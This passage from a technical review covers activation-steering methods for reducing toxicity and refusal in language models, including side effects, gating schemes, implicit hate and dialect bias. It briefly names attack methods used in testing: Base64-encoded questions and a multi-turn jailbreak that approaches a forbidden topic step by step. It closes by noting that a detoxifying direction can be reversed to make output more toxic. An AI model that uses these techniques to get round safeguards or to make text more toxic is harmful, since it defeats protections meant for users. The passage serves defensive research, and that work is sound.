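All eight combinations fail the control test, and only Contrastive Activation Addition on Gemma-7B passes the robustness test. Encoding the questions in Base64 causes most of the robustness failures, and seven of the eight combinations pass if we leave it out. On encoded questions, the steered models chose the intended answer 42 to 50 percent of the time, about the level of guessing between two options. Models of this size may be unable to read Base64 even without steering. Contrastive Activation Addition on Gemma-7B passes with Base64 included mainly because its steered probability of 0.58 was already close to guessing and had little room to fall.

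On Llama-2-7B-Chat, ITI and Contrastive Activation Addition both raised the probability of refusing to 0.77, but ITI lowered accuracy by 11 points and Contrastive Activation Addition did not lower it. The likelier cause is the size of ITI's edits, which moved the hidden state by an average distance of 59, 64 times as far as Contrastive Activation Addition's 0.9. Ding and colleagues suggest instead that ITI's direction overlaps more with directions that matter for general ability, but the two methods' overlap scores are almost the same (0.086 and 0.078). Since ITI's larger shift produced no extra refusals, a weaker setting might have avoided much of the damage.

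### Why other studies found little damage

Goyal and colleagues found that strong SAE steering against toxicity hardly changed benchmark accuracy. Their edits were also large, so size alone can't explain the losses that O'Brien and colleagues saw on Phi-3 Mini. O'Brien and colleagues edited an early layer, so most of the network computed on the altered state, while Goyal and colleagues edited later layers. The two studies also steered different features, and a refusal feature may overlap more with general abilities than a feature for swearwords does.

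The choice of benchmark explains part of the gap. On GSM8K the model has to write out a solution, so one early mistake can spoil the answer, whereas on most of Goyal and colleagues' benchmarks it chooses from fixed answers. But MMLU also has fixed answers, and Phi-3 Mini's score on it still fell sharply, so answer format can't be the whole explanation. GPT-2 Small's scores may have stayed stable because a weak model that starts near guessing level has little accuracy to lose.

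Small tests can miss moderate damage as well. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), which steers models toward a dialect, found changes of −1.5 to +2.5 points on 500 MMLU questions and 200 GSM8K problems. The paper's estimated sampling error is about 3.5 points for MMLU and 3.8 for GSM8K, so a test of this size would reveal a ten-point loss but not a two-point one.

Averages can also hide rare, severe failures. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, 915 of 942 severe failures came from one of 24 combinations of model and behaviour, a Llama model steered on its desire to create allies. Testing only the other combinations would have made the method look safe. The failures in this combination rose with the number of edited layers, from 30 with three layers to 261 with four and 624 with five, and the median increase in perplexity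 was 810 points.

### Predicting side effects before steering

Testing every candidate feature for side effects takes a lot of computing time. Duan therefore asks whether properties of an SAE feature can predict them before anyone steers with it. For 300 features in each of four models, Duan added the decoder vector at the last token of Wikipedia passages, at a strength of 1, and measured two things:

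- **Stability:** how similar the change in the next-token logits was from one passage to another.
- **Collateral change:** how many features in a later layer changed by more than 0.05, relative to the size of the change in the logits.

A regression then predicted these measures from statistics that can be computed without steering. These statistics include how closely the feature's decoder vector resembles its neighbours, how often the feature is active alongside others, and how strongly its vector would directly change the logits.

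The predictions were moderately accurate. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured numbers of disturbed features was 0.56 for GPT-2 Small, 0.61 for Pythia-70M, 0.38 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.63 for Llama-3.1-8B. Duan then used the predictions to choose features that the regression had not seen. In Llama, the features predicted to do best caused 26 percent less collateral change than those predicted to do worst, but they were no more stable. In GPT-2 Small they caused less collateral change and were also more stable, and in Gemma they caused only 4 percent less collateral change.

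The best single predictor of collateral change also differed between models. In GPT-2 Small it was crowding, meaning that other decoder vectors point in directions similar to the feature's, while in Llama it was the size of the feature's direct effect on the logits. An engineer would therefore have to steer with a few hundred features and refit the regression for each model and SAE.

None of this shows that the method works for detoxification. Duan sampled features of all kinds, used a modest strength, and measured changes in other features rather than text quality. When Duan doubled the strength on GPT-2 Small, the advantage in collateral change faded. The gradient formula is also less accurate for the large steps that detoxification often needs. For now, such a ranking could help an engineer decide which of several toxicity features to test first.

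### Keeping the hidden state in range

If large edits do harm by leaving the normal range, moving the edited state back should help. *A Coin Flip Per Token* combines three simple corrections:

1. Rescale the edited hidden state to its original length, as Toxification Reversal does for attention heads.
2. Keep its component along the steering vector between 0 and 40. If the vector points toward toxicity, the lower limit prevents the overshoot below zero that constant SAE steering can cause.
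3. Lower the probability of tokens that the model has already written.

On part of the toxicity test with Gemma-2-2B, the three corrections together lowered perplexity from about 82 to 30 and cut repetition to about a third. The third correction acts on token probabilities and reduces repetition directly, so the experiment doesn't show how much the other two contribute.

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* proposes a more elaborate correction, which adds noise to the edited state and then removes it with a network trained on ordinary hidden states. Adding more noise lets the network repair more of the damage, but presumably also undo more of the steering. On the base version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the correction improved the balance between expressing a concept and writing fluently under SAE steering.

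Editing fewer layers is another option. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, choosing how many layers to edit for each prompt, instead of always editing three, reduced the average rise in perplexity from 3.2 to 2.0 points and slightly increased the effect on behaviour. Most of the improvement came from the one combination with the severe failures.

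### Steering only where the text looks toxic

An edit that switches itself off on harmless text avoids much of the damage. The conditional tiers of Goyal and colleagues switch the edit fully on or off. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS) instead varies its strength continuously with a gate g, a number between 0 and 1 that a small classifier computes from each token's hidden state:

g(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ · h + b)))

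h′ = (1 − g(h)) · h + g(h) · T(h)

T can be any steering method. If T adds a vector αv, the second formula becomes h′ = h + g(h) · αv. If the gate g(h) were 0.95 at "idiot" and 0.03 at "thank", the edit would be about 32 times as strong at "idiot" as at "thank".

The classifier needs few examples. In the toxicity test, DSAS fitted one per layer to 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences, using each sentence's average hidden state because nobody had labelled the individual tokens. The test used provocative prompts from a dataset called TET and chose the strongest reduction that raised perplexity on Wikipedia by at most 5 percent and lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 3 percent. The table gives toxicity in percent, without and with the gate:

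| Steering method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 13.7 → 8.6 | 4.5 → 3.5 | 14.2 → 9.8 |
| ITI | 16.5 → 11.8 | 7.0 → 3.2 | 18.8 → 13.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 → 4.0 | 6.5 → 2.3 | 15.6 → 12.8 |

Like Linear-AcT, LinEAS shifts and rescales hidden states, but it trains the edits for all layers together. The gate helped in all nine cases and slowed generation by only about 2 to 6 percent compared with ungated steering.

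The gate allows stronger steering where it is needed. DSAS often worked best at about twice the usual strength. One reason is that steering methods fit their edits to sentence averages, which mix toxic and harmless words. In Gemma 2 2B, the average distance between clearly toxic and clearly harmless tokens was 2.84 times the distance between the sentence averages.

The perplexity limit is weak evidence of the quality of replies to toxic prompts, however, because Wikipedia text is mostly harmless and the gate is nearly closed there. In one example, bananas stood in for toxicity. After a fairy-tale opening, ungated Contrastive Activation Addition wrote about programming, while the gated version continued the story. A sentence about a monkey that eats bananas did activate the edit, and the gated version then avoided bananas but wrote nonsense about text files.

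### Steering a random half of the tokens

*A Coin Flip Per Token* needs no classifier. Its main method decides at random whether to edit each token t:

h′_t = h_t + m_t · αv, where m_t is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise

Random gating with p = 1 is ordinary constant steering, which edits every token. On Llama-3.1-8B, gating with p = 0.5 kept over 95 percent of the toxicity reduction from constant steering at the same strength. On Gemma-2-2B, perplexity and repetition both increased with the share of edited tokens, so skipping some tokens made the text more fluent.

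Steering half the tokens is enough, probably in part because each edit also affects later tokens through the key-value cache. Full steering may also have been stronger than necessary, because the study used a strength close to the point where toxicity stops falling much. Steering every token at half the strength would be a useful comparison, because it might reduce toxicity as much and preserve as much fluency.

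Other behaviours need more frequent edits. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B, as the fall in average toxicity and the rise in the probability that a classifier detects fear:

| Probability p of editing a token | Fall in toxicity | Rise in fear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 0.3 | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 0.7 | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 0.9 | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Editing fewer tokens generally requires a greater strength. Editing a fraction p of the tokens at strength α gives an average strength of pα per token, so editing a quarter of them at strength 8 gives the same average as editing all of them at strength 2. The study found that the best strength rose as p fell, but the published curve is for fear, not toxicity.

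A second version makes one random choice per text. With probability p, it edits a window of the first 32 or 64 tokens, and otherwise it edits none. With a window of 32 and p = 0.9, it lowered Gemma's toxicity by 0.230 while editing only 27 percent of the tokens. This suggests that early tokens matter most for toxicity. Setting p to 1 would make more sense for safety, because any lower value leaves some texts unsteered.

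Random gating also edits harmless text as often as toxic text, which DSAS largely avoids. But DSAS applies little or no steering to abuse that its classifier doesn't recognise.

### What the methods miss, and what they wrongly suppress

**Implicit hate.** Most detoxification research targets swearing, threats and open insults. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) points out that Detoxify was trained mostly on such text, and instead uses a classifier trained on veiled hostility. With that classifier, Pythia-1B's average maximum toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was 0.548 without detoxification, 0.450 with a word filter, 0.401 with DPO, 0.286 with RAD and 0.245 with IF-GUIDE's own method, which changes how the model learns from toxic training text. Methods built for open abuse can therefore reduce veiled hostility too, but the comparison does not include activation steering.

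Wang and colleagues steered attention heads on prompts from the Implicit Hate dataset. With 36 heads of LLaMA-3-8B, doubling the strength from 5 to 10 lowered toxicity from 0.214 to 0.124, but raised perplexity from 17 to 38 and cut the fluency grade from 1.28 to 0.57 out of 2. The toxicity scores came from Detoxify, so they may mostly reflect open insults. Only the small human evaluation explicitly counted implicit toxicity too. Automatic scorers are generally unreliable for implicit toxicity. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which language models learned to write veiled abuse that standard classifiers missed, and in which even GPT-4o often misread hateful metaphors.

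**Other languages.** The toxicity steering experiments described above used English prompts. The nearest evidence is Ding and colleagues' Chinese test, where the probability of refusing was 85 to 103 percent of its value in English. Steering vectors from English examples may therefore keep some of their effect in Chinese, but it isn't clear how much, because the models might refuse at a different rate in Chinese even without steering. Toxicity steering may also transfer less well than refusal steering, since insults and slurs differ more between languages than polite refusals do.

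None of the toxicity experiments follows a conversation over many turns, and most score a single continuation of a prompt, often only 20 tokens long. O'Brien and colleagues tested refusal over many turns, using an attack that approaches a forbidden topic step by step. Holding the refusal feature at 12 lowered the attack's average success rate from 56 to 33 percent, while a safety instruction in the prompt lowered it to 29 percent with almost no loss of accuracy. Long conversations could also worsen the side effects of steering, because edited tokens accumulate in the cache and influence every later turn.

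**Dialect and identity terms.** Toxicity scorers are biased against identity terms, as *A Coin Flip Per Token* also notes, and this bias can affect the steering vector as well as the reported scores. If a scorer overrates the toxicity of a dialect, the "toxic" examples will include more of that dialect, and the vector will point partly away from it. SASA's classifier could learn the same bias from its labelled comments.

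Some evidence suggests that a steering vector can change a model's use of dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that models tend to continue African American English in standard English, and used steering to counteract this. In 73 percent of judgements, human raters found that the steered continuation matched the dialect better. None of the detoxification studies above measures whether detoxification removes dialect or harmless references to identity. One could test this by counting dialect features and identity terms in harmless text before and after detoxification.

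**Deliberate misuse.** Anyone who can edit a model's hidden states can also reverse a detoxifying direction to make its output more toxic.
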